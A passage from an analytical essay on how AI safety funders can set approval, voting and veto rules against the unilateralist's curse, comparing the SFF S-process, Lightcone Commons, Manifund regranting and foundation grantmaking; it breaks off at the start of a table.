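The comparison ignores the cost of reviews. A committee's five funders could review each proposal in turn and stop once the result was settled. Under a two-approval rule, they would need 2.9 reviews per proposal on average. Two funders who can each act alone need only 1.35, because the second reviews only what the first refuses. The two-approval rule uses about 1.6 more reviews per proposal, and at L = 5 it gains 0.10. The extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about 6% of the value of a good project. For a good grant worth $42,000 to the world after its costs, the limit would be about $2,700 per review.

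Reviews also delay decisions. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee whose members review at the same time decides fastest, and a hierarchy slowest. Having members review in turn requires fewer reviews but makes applicants wait longer. A large group can limit both the number of reviews and the delay by using small panels. For example, five of the SFF's 40 Speculators, picked at random, could review each proposal, and that would be enough for the results in the table.

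The rules work less well if a funder ignores them. If one of the five ignores the two-approval rule and pays whenever its own judgment is favourable, harmful projects go ahead 34% of the time instead of 26%. At L = 5 the value falls from 0.741 to 0.705, but the rule still helps, because the value would be only 0.562 if all five acted alone. At L = 20 a single defector does much more damage. Under a three-approval rule, it would raise the share of harmful projects that go ahead from 6% to at least 20%, the share it approves itself.

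A funder who knows that someone else will check a project may also become less careful. Suppose the two-approval rule leads each funder to approve 80% of good projects and 30% of harmful ones. Harmful projects then go ahead 47% of the time, and at L = 5 the value drops to 0.658. That removes almost half of the gain from requiring a second approval.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found that judges who can each accept a project alone should set a higher bar than judges whose decisions others will check. In one of their examples, two judges adjust their bars in this way, and gains and losses are equal. The polyarchy, where either judge can accept a project, did better than the hierarchy, where both must approve it, when fewer than half of the proposals were good. With fixed approval probabilities, by contrast, a worse mix of proposals always favours the hierarchy.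 The case for a second approval is therefore weaker if funders already allow for the unilateralist's curse by raising their own bars. But Sah and Stiglitz also found that independent judges who each maximise their own results generally don't set the bars that would be best for the group.

The model also limits funders to telling each other yes or no. Two funders who each strongly favour a project count the same as two who barely approve, so averaging funders' estimates will usually work better than counting their votes.

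Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged an action to be a bad idea may have stopped preparing to take it, so a vote among those still able to take it is biased towards approval. Similarly, funders who think a kind of outreach is harmful may no longer review such proposals, so a panel made up only of funders who still review them would miss those objections. Including a few people who understand the area but don't fund it would reduce this bias.

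### Projects that only one person understands

The assumption that every good project is worth the same favours the higher bar. Venture capitalists reject that assumption for their riskiest decisions. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that major venture capital firms let one partner approve an early investment by championing it, but use majority votes for later investments. The partners say they use the one-partner rule to catch outliers. A company may be outstanding in one respect and flawed in others, so that only the partner who sees its strength votes for it.

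Suppose that in the worked example one proposal in a hundred is exceptional but hard to understand, and each funder approves it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7. With five funders, it gets funded 83% of the time under a one-yes rule, 47% if it needs two approvals and 16% if it needs three. A one-yes rule then beats a two-approval rule only if the exceptional project is worth more than about 50 ordinary good ones at L = 5, or about 220 at L = 20. Many people in AI safety believe that a few grants account for most of the good. How much better those grants are than ordinary good ones affects the choice of rule as much as how much harm a bad grant does.

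An investor can lose no more than the amount invested, so the venture capital rule is less risky for investors than it would be for funders of hazardous research. The firms' own practice suggests a compromise in which the number of approvals depends on the project's stage. A single funder could pay for a small pilot if the pilot could do little damage, and a larger follow-up grant could require more approvals.

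A few projects may also be far worse than the rest. Sah and Stiglitz found that a long tail of very bad projects improves a polyarchy's results relative to a hierarchy's. Their model assumes that each judge is more likely to reject a worse project, so even a polyarchy rarely accepts the very worst. If Armstrong is right that people's errors about extreme risks grow with the stakes, this result fails for the projects with the highest stakes.

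### When funders share their errors

The tables so far assume that the funders' errors are independent of one another. Now suppose that part of the error is common to all the funders, and let r again be the common part's share of the variance. The table shows how r affects the chance that at least one of five funders backs the earlier project with a true value of −1, and the chance that all five refuse a project with a true value of +1.

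| Shared part of the variance (r) | At least one of five backs the project at −1 | All five refuse the project at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder. If all funders make the same judgment, they are effectively one funder, and no unusually optimistic funder can back a project that the others reject. But shared errors also make it more likely that all five refuse the good project. The chance rises from one in 10,000 when their errors are independent to about one in 70 when half the variance is shared, and to about one in six when all of it is. A field whose funders think alike may therefore seem safe because lone funders rarely back something the others reject, even though it has lost most of its protection against a shared blind spot.

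Shared errors also weaken the protection that a high bar gives. The next table compares the five funders in the worked example when their errors are independent and when half the variance is shared (r = 0.5):

| Approvals needed | Good, independent | Harmful, independent | Good, half shared | Harmful, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 94% | 49% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 86% | 27% |
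| 3 | 84% | 6% | 74% | 15% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 59% | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 37% | 2.4% |

If funders judge identically, every row becomes 70% and 20%, the same as for one funder.

When half the variance in funders' errors is shared, the best rule is to require one approval at L = 1, two at L = 5 and four at L = 20. When errors are independent, the best rule is to require two, two and three. Whether to raise or lower the bar when funders think alike therefore depends on L. Shared errors make the results worse under any rule. The best value falls from 0.741 to 0.638 at L = 5, and from 0.637 to 0.387 at L = 20.

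Requiring more approvals still works better than reducing the number of funders, but the advantage is smaller than when errors were independent. When half the variance is shared and one approval is enough, the best number of funders at L = 5 is three, with a value of 0.615. Five funders with a two-approval rule do only 0.02 better, compared with 0.10 when errors were independent. At L = 20, the advantage shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16.

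### Why no approval rule removes a shared error

Li and Hai explain this limit with a model in which each judge's error is the sum of a part shared by all judges and a part of its own. A rule that requires k approvals accepts a project if the kth most favourable judgment meets the threshold. Changing k changes which judge's individual error affects the decision, but the shared error is the same in every judgment. If all five funders overrate a project because they have read the same mistaken essay, the third most favourable judgment contains that mistake just as the first does.

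Adding more funders of the same kind doesn't help much either. Suppose a lone funder is right about a kind of project with probability F(z), where F is the normal distribution function used earlier. As the number of funders grows, the chance that a majority is right approaches F(z/√r) rather than 1. In the example with r = 0.5, one funder alone refuses 30% of good projects and accepts 20% of harmful ones, while a majority of infinitely many funders would still refuse 23% and accept 12%.

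Replacing majority approval with a better rule can't remove the limit. At L = 5, the best possible rule for infinitely many such funders requires about 30% of them to approve and is worth 0.68. Ten funders with independent errors can reach 0.84.

Unanimous approval can be a bad sign. When five funders make independent errors, all five approve a harmful project about three times in 10,000, but when half the variance in their errors is shared, this happens 74 times as often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) argues similarly that people who consult several AI systems can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one, and that shared errors make unanimous mistakes more common.

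Li and Hai describe a case in which approval by all nine members is weaker evidence for a proposal than approval by eight. This can happen if members share more of their errors on bad proposals than on good ones. Among AI safety funders, it might happen with a fashionable idea whose dangers nobody in their circle has thought about. Asking someone outside the circle to argue against a grant that everybody likes would be a useful check.

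### Which inputs matter most

The formula needs the share of harmful proposals, the cost L of a harmful project relative to a good one, and the two approval probabilities g and h. Calculations with shared errors also need r. Nobody has published reliable estimates of any of these for AI safety funders. Some errors in them matter much less than others, as the best rules for five independent funders show:

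| Assumptions | Approvals at L = 5 | Approvals at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The original example (g = 0.7, h = 0.2, 10% harmful) | 2 | 3 |
| Better judgment (g = 0.8, h = 0.1) | 2 | 3 |
| Worse judgment (g = 0.6, h = 0.3) | 2 | 3 |
| 2% of proposals harmful | 2 | 2 |
| 30% of proposals harmful | 3 | 4 |
| Generous funders (g = 0.9, h = 0.5) | 4 | 5 |
| Cautious funders (g = 0.3, h = 0.02) | 1 | 1 |

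The rule depends heavily on how cautious or generous the funders are, but it doesn't change if they become moderately better or worse at telling good projects from harmful ones. If funders already refuse most good projects and almost all harmful ones, requiring a second approval loses more than it gains, even at L = 20.

This is the main reason to be careful about applying the example to AI safety. The funders in the example approve 65% of proposals, while grantmaking.ai funded fewer than 6%. That difference doesn't prove that real funders belong in the last row. A programme with $1 million has to refuse most good proposals because it runs out of money, so its low approval rate is weak evidence of how well its judges spot harm. The model also leaves out projects that achieve nothing, which probably account for many refusals.

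Funders could separate these cases by recording, for each proposal they review, whether they think it would do harm and whether they would fund it if they had the money. After a few years, they could compare their predictions of harm with what happened, including for projects they refused but others funded.

The share of harmful proposals may depend on the rule. Sah argues that inventors will come up with few unfamiliar projects if an economy almost always rejects them. A stricter rule could therefore discourage people from proposing both harmful projects and unusual good ones. A funder that estimated the share from last year's applications would have to estimate it again after changing the rule.

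### Estimating the inputs from past decisions

Li and Hai tested a method for choosing a rule from past votes. They asked 28 AI language models to approve or reject about 1,500 items already known to be correct or incorrect: factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that often attract false replies. They used half the items to estimate how often each model was right and how far the models shared errors, then tested the resulting rules on the other half.

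Choosing the number of approvals by weighing how bad each of the two errors is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a majority vote. Allowing for shared errors changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases but reduced the average loss by only another 3 percentage points. A funder with limited time should therefore start with the share of proposals that are harmful and how much harm they would do.

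Although the items in this experiment were much easier to mark than grants, its results are a warning to funders who use AI models as extra reviewers. Errors by models from different families had an average correlation of almost 0.6. When Li and Hai gave the same model the same item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, so asking again added almost no information.

Funders could look for shared errors without waiting for results by counting how often they disagree. Sasahara and colleagues define a visible split as a vote with at least two judges on each side. In the worked example, the five funders would visibly split on 42% of proposals if their errors were independent, and on 27% if half the variance were shared. A panel that splits much less often than independent errors would produce may have shared errors. Before drawing that conclusion, Sasahara and colleagues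 say one should rule out two other explanations, that many of the proposals were easy to judge or that some judges are better than others.

A panel can be working well even if its members often disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. A narrow vote still deserves less trust than a clear one. When 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

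Some inputs, especially L, will stay uncertain whatever funders measure. Li and Hai suggest working out which rule is best across the whole plausible range. If L is between 1 and 5 in the original example, two approvals are always best, so the exact figure doesn't matter. If L is between 5 and 20, the best rule changes from two approvals to three at 5.8. Requiring three approvals loses only 0.02 per proposal if L is 5, while requiring two loses 0.29 if L is 20. Three is therefore the safer choice for a funder who can't say which end of the range is more likely.

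## Dividing one pool of money among several independent judges

A donor with several advisers can give each of them a share of the money to direct, instead of combining their opinions into one yes or no on each project. A project can then get funded even if only one adviser understands it. This lets a field with few donors act on many different judgments. The drawback, as with any rule that requires only one approval, is that an adviser who badly overrates a harmful project can fund it.

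AI safety donors mainly divide money among independent judges through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) S-process, the Lightcone Commons platform, and Manifund's regrantors, who are given budgets.

### How the S-process works

The S stands for "simulation", because judges and donors can try out many possible divisions of the money before settling on one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the core of the method, and later rounds have kept it. A round goes roughly like this:

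1. An organisation applies. To be sure that the judges will consider it, it needs a small early grant from one of the SFF's Speculators.
2. Each judge skims the applications and chooses some to investigate.
3. For each of these projects, the judge draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually falls, since the first $100,000 may pay for a founder's salary and the tenth for something the project hardly needs.
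4. The judges vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves.
5. The donor draws similar curves for the judges, showing how much they value each further dollar spent on each judge's advice.
6. Software gives the judges turns. On each turn, a little of the judge's money goes to the project whose next dollar that judge values most.
7. The donor makes any final changes and pays.

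Suppose a donor trusts two judges, Ana and Ben, with $200,000 each. They value each successive $100,000 for two projects as follows:

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, project X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana, project Y | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, project X | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, project Y | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to X. Ben also likes X best, but X already has its first $100,000 and he values a second $100,000 there at only 4, so he gives to Y. On the next turn, Ana gives to X again and Ben gives to Y again, so both projects end up with $200,000. The real software moves money in much smaller steps ($1,000 in the 2021 round).

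The software compares each judge's numbers only with that judge's other numbers. If Ben multiplied all his figures by 100, nothing would change, so judges can't get more money for their favourites by inflating all their numbers. A judge can sometimes gain by hiding an interest in a project that somebody else will fund anyway, which saves money for a favourite that nobody else likes. The process relies on judges not doing this.

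### Why one excited judge is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one judge is excited about, even if the others aren't. Suppose one of six judges values a project's first dollar at 9, the other five value it at 0, and all six value their next-best option at 5. When the judges take turns, the judge who values it at 9 funds the project. If the donor followed the average of the six curves, the project would score 1.5 and get nothing.

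The 2025 round used a little of both approaches. The software added a simulated judge to the twelve human ones. Its curves averaged everybody else's, and it directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended. This made a large difference to a few organisations. FAR.AI, for example, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, although none of the three groups of human judges recommended more than $170,000 for it. Broad but mild support probably explains part of this. FAR.AI had also agreed to take most of the money as a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give, and the software raised the scores of applicants who did that.

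About a third of the 88 recommendations the SFF listed for 2025 drew all their money from one of the three groups of judges. Judges could publicly object to a recommendation, but an objection didn't stop the money. They objected to only two recommendations, one of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and one of $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. This suggests judges rarely felt strongly enough to object in public, though they may have had private doubts about other grants.

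A limited budget gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because a judge with a fixed share of a pool has to fund projects that look better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. Suppose twelve judges with independent errors assess a harmful project worth −1. If each judge funded anything that looked better than nothing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would fund it. If competition for their money means that a project has to look at least as good as +1, the chance falls to 24%. This protection weakens as the pool grows, because judges with more money also fund projects they rank lower.

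### How much the donor still decides

Twelve judges don't have equal influence, because the donor decides how much to trust each of them. In 2025 the SFF expected the three judges in its Freedom group, which focuses on AI's effects on human freedom, to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million. The three judges in the Fairness group, which focuses on people with little power, directed $1.8 million, about an eighth as much.

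The donor can also act outside the process. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round ended, while the process produced a recommendation of $223,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to the 2026 round, Tallinn or an adviser to the fund also chooses the Speculators. More than 95% of the applications that judges evaluated in past rounds had a Speculator's grant, so people the donor trusts also largely control which applications reach the judges.

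The SFF has tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. Matching pledges made up 28% of the 2025 recommendations. FAR.AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it must raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to collect its full $719,000 pledge. The SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists the judges' recommendations for money beyond what Tallinn gave, so other donors can use them without running their own process.

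The SFF had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but Tallinn and Moskovitz are paying about $63 million for the main round alone. Having a second donor makes the pool less likely to disappear but doesn't increase the number of judges.

### A judge's criticism and the organisers' reply

In July 2026, before the donors decided, one of the round's judges published *SFF is very suboptimal*. The judge said that the required tasks alone took much longer than the suggested 30 hours, and that doing them well took longer still. One task was to score 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4 in an hour by looking at the top of each. The applications were so long that the judge thought they had read none in full, and judges often relied on AI-written summaries.

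The critic also doubted that the curves always expressed what judges believed. One experienced judge's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, the judge changed the curves for some applicants. Matching pledges caused more trouble, because the organisers explained the details only at the end and the critic expected that several judges had left the settings at their defaults. A second judge, who may have drawn the $1.7 million curves, endorsed the whole post but said those curves had made more sense in context.

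Applicants also had to fill in an unusually long form and then wait five months after the deadline for a decision, in a round that runs once a year. A project that needs a year's funding before it can hire anyone may not survive the wait, and its plans may be out of date by the time the judges finish.

The organisers replied in the comments with corrections. Judges had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but they had to form opinions on only 50. The software also let them divide up the detailed investigations. A search of the edit log found one of the critic's notes reversed and three cut short. Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait for the main round. The organisers feared that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with serious ones for the judges' time. They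 promised to interview judges and improve the software, but they did not answer the complaint that the curves misrepresented judges' views.

That complaint matters most for the method's main purpose, preserving independent judgments. Six judges who leave the same setting at its default, or read the same incomplete AI summary, share an error that none of them chose. The organisers could easily check for this by showing each judge the grants their curves would produce with several budgets and asking whether they agree with those grants.

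The critic guessed that the SFF's grants achieve more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget, and thought the fund was substantially better than nothing. If the true figure were close to half, fixing the process could be worth nearly as much as another round of grants. Two judges' impressions aren't enough to establish that figure, but they do show that people who know the process well found it hard to express their opinions through it.

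### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka and his colleagues, who had helped develop the SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons, a version of the S-process that any large donor can join. Evaluators submit a ranked funding order. For example, money might go to project A until another dollar there is no better than a dollar for project B, then to both, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators and follow their lists.

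When two funders want to support the same project, *Lightcone Commons* splits the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a large funder has $300,000 and a small one has $100,000. Both rank project A first, but the large funder would fund it up to $240,000 and the small one only up to $120,000. Both would spend any money left on project B.

| | Large funder | Small funder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
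| First $120,000 for A | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Next $120,000 for A | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| First $120,000 for B | $90,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Last $40,000 for B | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The two funders split the cost of A three to one until the small funder no longer wants to give more to A, and the large funder then pays for the rest. They split the cost of B in the same way until the large funder runs out of money. Neither has to wait to see whether the other will pay.

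Now suppose the small funder decides that A is harmful and gives it nothing. No funder or evaluator on the platform can block another funder's grant, so the large funder pays the full $240,000 for A and has $60,000 left for B. The small funder gives its whole $100,000 to B. The objection has changed who pays for each project, but the totals are still $240,000 for A and $160,000 for B.

The small funder can still affect the outcome by persuading the large one, since both see nearly all the evaluations and evaluators can comment on one another's work. When a funder changes its final allocation, all the others get a chance to respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own list. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again. The one exception to the rule against blocking is that Habryka's team can refuse to handle a payment through its own nonprofit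 or company, and the funder then has to send the money directly.

The same example shows when a funder gains by hiding its preferences. A small funder that likes A could pretend not to, so that the large funder pays for all of it. Here the small funder gains nothing, because if it had helped pay for A, the large funder would have spent the money it saved on B. But if the large funder's second choice were a project the small funder disliked, hiding its interest in A would leave less money for that project and more for B.

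Lightcone Commons planned to hold a grant round every three months and to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first. At launch, funders had tentatively committed about $24 million, roughly 60% of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. By mid-November 2026, the *Lightcone Commons* website reported that the first round's grants had been decided.

The platform fixes several problems that the SFF's judges complained about. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings, and applicants answer only four required questions. Donors can choose how much work to do. Habryka suggests two or three hours for a donor who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who picks among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 for one who chooses projects directly.

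Ten hours is little time to find out whether somebody has good judgment about AI safety, so donors will probably lean on reputation, and the best-known evaluators may end up directing most of the money. Habryka also selects the evaluators, except for those whom a funder brings along. His staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's own preferences. They could, even if every evaluator means to judge independently, because with hundreds of applications they have to choose which to read first.

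### Money between rounds

Projects that can't wait for a funding round can approach a direct grantor, who has a budget from a funder for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project then wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 of that award refills the grantor's budget instead of going to the project.

Refills address what Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so it can keep its own money. A grantor can start a promising project early without losing anything if others later agree. But a grantor who backs a project that nobody else understands gets no refill, even if the project is good. Over several rounds, grantors who anticipate other people's opinions will have more to spend than those who disagree with them. Funders can offset this by topping up the budgets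 of grantors whose unpopular choices turned out well, and the platform has tools for this.

### Regranting at Manifund

With regranting, each of Manifund's regrantors finds and funds projects alone, without a shared round. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund (2026) proposed starting 10 to 15 people on $100,000 each and giving more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and another 20 on $50,000 each.

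Manifund's case for part-time regrantors is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Everyone knows a few good opportunities through their work or friends, and a professional who has already funded the obvious projects has to search harder for the next one. Handing out 20 new budgets is also easier than hiring, training and managing 20 grantmakers. The argument depends on picking the right people and on not giving them much more than they can spend well.

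Every new regrantor is another person who can fund a project alone. If all of them assessed the same project, and its true value was −2, the chance that at least one would fund it would rise from 26% with 13 regrantors to 55% with 35. The real risk is lower, because regrantors mostly find their own projects and rarely all see the same one, and a small budget limits what each can pay for.

Some harmful projects are cheap, though, and a cautious donor might have wanted a second opinion on one of the successes that Manifund lists. In January 2024 a single regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $190,000 towards a set of about 3,600 questions testing hazardous knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity. To be useful, the questions had to reveal whether a model had this knowledge without teaching it to anyone who read them. Researchers now use the set as a standard test of methods for making AI models forget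 such knowledge.

### From $143,000 to $160 million

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, which began as a six-month research project on how the internal structure of AI models develops during training. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it a total of $143,000, its first research funding. Later that year it got about $455,000 more, which Manifund credits entirely to the SFF. According to the SFF's records, $29,400 of that came through Lightspeed Grants, which had separate judges.

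Manifund and the SFF continued their support in 2024, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

Manifund treats these grants as investments in a company. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20% of Resolution's grant, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the original $143,000 into $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one grant more than paid for the entire regranting programme, which had cost $5.2 million.

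The conclusion depends on the assumptions. Manifund calls giving Timaeus 20% of the credit conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but at 10% the stake would be worth only $3.8 million. Only $108 million of Resolution's grant is firm, and using that figure instead of $160 million makes the stake worth $5.15 million, just under the cost of the programme. A real investor's share also shrinks whenever a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three years after 2023, the stake would be worth about $3.9 million.

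A more basic problem is that the calculation measures money raised. Resolution has yet to show what its grant will achieve, and if Coefficient has overrated it, Manifund's method would count Coefficient's mistake as the regrantors' success. By this measure, the best regrantor is whoever most accurately predicts what the dominant funder will like. That skill helps good teams get started early, but when the dominant funder is wrong, the field needs nearly the opposite from its other funders.

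Manifund also chose this example, in posts that promote regranting and ask for donations. To find its top successes, it had an AI model rank its past regrants, then described six of the highest. Looking at the best grants is reasonable because a few large successes can justify many failures, but any programme that makes enough grants will have some impressive ones. In a fairer test, people outside Manifund would judge the results of every regrant from 2023 and compare them with the results of similar-sized grants that another fund made that year. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so someone else could run this test.

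Regrantors can act early. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that Manifund's support let the group start months sooner. The SFF's larger grant arrived that autumn, so without the regrantors Timaeus would probably still have started, but later. Four regrantors and several SFF judges had also backed the group well before the Coefficient grants of 2025. Because several people understood the project, it provides little evidence about whether regranting rescues projects that only one person understands.

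### How the methods compare with a foundation

A foundation with permanent staff is the usual alternative, and Coefficient is the obvious example to set beside the others.

| | Independence of judgments | Can one enthusiast fund a project? | Speed | If the main donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process at the SFF | Fairly high, but judges read one another's notes and use the same software | Yes, up to the judge's share | About five months; Speculators are faster | Roughly half the 2026 pool goes |
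| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators can specialise, but one team selects most of them | Yes, and so can any funder | About two months in the first round; direct grants are faster | Others can adjust, with a smaller pool |
| Manifund regranting | Highest, since regrantors act separately | Yes, up to the regrantor's budget | No rounds to wait for | Budgets shrink unless other donors refill them |
| Coefficient | Lower, since staff share an employer and a main donor | Less easily | Six weeks for Resolution's $160 million | Most of the money goes |

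Spreading decisions among many people isn't always faster. Resolution counts six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. A foundation that already trusts a team can move quickly, while the SFF's judges had to wait for one another. Small projects are more likely to benefit from regrantors and Speculators, because a large foundation's staff may not have time to look at them.

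*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an earlier essay by the SFF's critic, lists other things that foundations do better. Foundation staff can make private grants, promise future support and attach conditions to a grant, and one staff member can follow an organisation for years. A temporary judge can only express a wish, and the grantee can't know whether that judge will have any influence next year. A commenter added that foundations can decide that a project should exist and then look for people to run it, as the Rockefeller Foundation did when it helped create molecular biology.

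Staff at the organisation that runs the SFF replied that the contrast was exaggerated. Of the 6 to 12 judges, 3 to 6 have usually served in an earlier round, and permanent staff and a stable group of 30 to 40 Speculators preserve much of the knowledge. Speculators and regrantors can also seek out people to start projects, but another commenter thought their budgets were too small for fields such as biology, where a single grant may need to be several hundred thousand dollars.

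The essay and Habryka disagree about which arrangement makes it easier to mislead a donor. The essay argues that competing judges have a strong reason to tell donors what they want to hear, since that is how they get money to direct. On Lightcone Commons, the judges' 2% fee adds a direct financial reason. Habryka answered that a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to protect one another, whereas judges with different worldviews criticise one another's choices in front of the donor. This should expose weak arguments as long as the judges' worldviews really do differ.

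A donor can combine the two arrangements. Lightcone Commons allows funds, foundations and research groups to act as evaluators, so a donor can let a foundation's specialists direct part of a pool and let individuals who disagree with them direct the rest. The foundation can then use its experience, and a project that its staff reject can still get money from another evaluator.

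## Deciding which grants need a second approval or can be vetoed

When one evaluator funds a project that a foundation's staff rejected, the staff may have missed the project's strengths, or they may have found a real danger. Funders can guard against dangerous grants by requiring a second approval or giving someone a veto. Both safeguards also stop some good projects, so funders should use them sparingly.

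### How a veto lets the most pessimistic funder decide

Suppose five funders each hold a veto over a good project with a true value of +1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before. A funder blocks the project if its estimate is below zero, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five let the project through is 0.84^5, or 42%. With ten veto holders, it is 18%. Among good projects, vetoes block the modestly good ones most often. With five veto holders, a project worth +2 would go ahead about 89% of the time, but one worth +0.5 only 16% of the time.

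Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a group's action as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. In a Norse myth they cite, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but members also defend them as good for everyone. In 2011 the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would impede peace talks.

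A veto holder can correct for the curse much as a funder can by raising its bar. The veto matters only if everyone else would let the project go ahead, so the holder should ask whether the project would still look harmful if all the others had judged it good. In the earlier example, where good and harmful projects are equally common, four veto holders should each block a project only if they estimate its value to be below −1. A project worth +1 then goes ahead 91% of the time instead of 50%, while one worth −1 does so only 6% of the time.

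### Three rules for funders who disagree

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest three rules for people who still disagree after sharing what they know. The rules let people keep their own views but require them to act on a wider judgment than their own.

One rule is to defer to an existing institution, such as a law or a professional custom. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. A funder could follow this rule by making a grant for risky research conditional on a similar review. But applicants may be able to choose the institution. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every country follows its own laws, the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Similarly, an applicant whom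 one charity refuses to host may find a less careful one.

If no suitable institution exists, funders can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for continuing. If AI safety funders disagreed about paying for tests of whether models can help design a pathogen, they could pause those grants for a few months while they worked out conditions.

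Another rule is for the funders who could pay to follow a majority vote. With five funders, a project worth −1 wins a majority 3% of the time and one worth +1 wins it 97% of the time. In the philosophers' calculations, voting does almost as well as perfect knowledge would. Voting works because the result depends on the middle estimate. Suppose five funders value a project at +3, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. The first funder would fund it alone, but the middle estimate is −1, so the vote fails. It would fail even if the first estimate were +300, although the average would then be positive. Voting also reduces bias, as long as the funders don't all have the same biases.

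Funders then have to decide who votes. The people who could pay for a grant are easy to list, but they may not be the best judges, and others may suffer from their mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions affected think the action would do harm. A funder can't poll millions of people about a grant, but it can ask those most exposed to a mistake, though they may also be the applicant's rivals. For example, an established policy group could lose its access to officials if a clumsy newcomer offends them, but it could also lose money and attention to a competent newcomer. Funders should ask such a group for evidence without giving it a vote.

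A funder may want to vote on a grant but intend to pay for it even if the others reject it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a country that takes this position on a plan to cool the climate. They see a case for excluding the country from the vote, because it isn't giving up some of its freedom to decide as the others are, and because exclusion might encourage it to accept the rule. If one of five funders takes this position and can pay for the grant alone, excluding it doesn't change which projects go ahead, provided that the other four still need three approvals. A project worth −1 gets money about 17% of the time whether or not that funder votes, compared with 3% if all five accept the result. The four would do better to show the fifth their evidence of harm than to argue about whether it can vote.

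When a vote is impractical, a funder can pay for a grant only if it thinks most of the funders able to pay would agree. If every funder predicts the others' views correctly, the result is the same as in a real vote. Even poor predictions help a little, as long as the most optimistic funders realise that they are unusually optimistic. But the rule doesn't restrain a funder that assumes the others share its view of the grant.

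When one funder dominates a field, people may consider only what that funder would think, rather than what most funders would think. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), reported in 2023 that some of its fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. A funder can guard against this by writing down why each other funder would object and ignoring any objection that amounts to "the largest funder wouldn't like it".

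### Sorting grants by the harm they could do

Collecting several opinions on every small grant would be slow, and most small grants can't do much damage, so a funder can reserve extra approvals for the proposals that need them. In the earlier example, two funders each approve 70% of good projects and 20% of harmful ones, and there are 900 good proposals and 100 harmful ones. Suppose a quick check correctly flags 80 of the harmful proposals and wrongly flags 180 of the good ones. Flagged proposals need both funders to approve, and the rest need only one. L is again the damage from a harmful project divided by the benefit of a good one.

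| Rule | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Value per proposal at L = 5 | Value per proposal at L = 20 |
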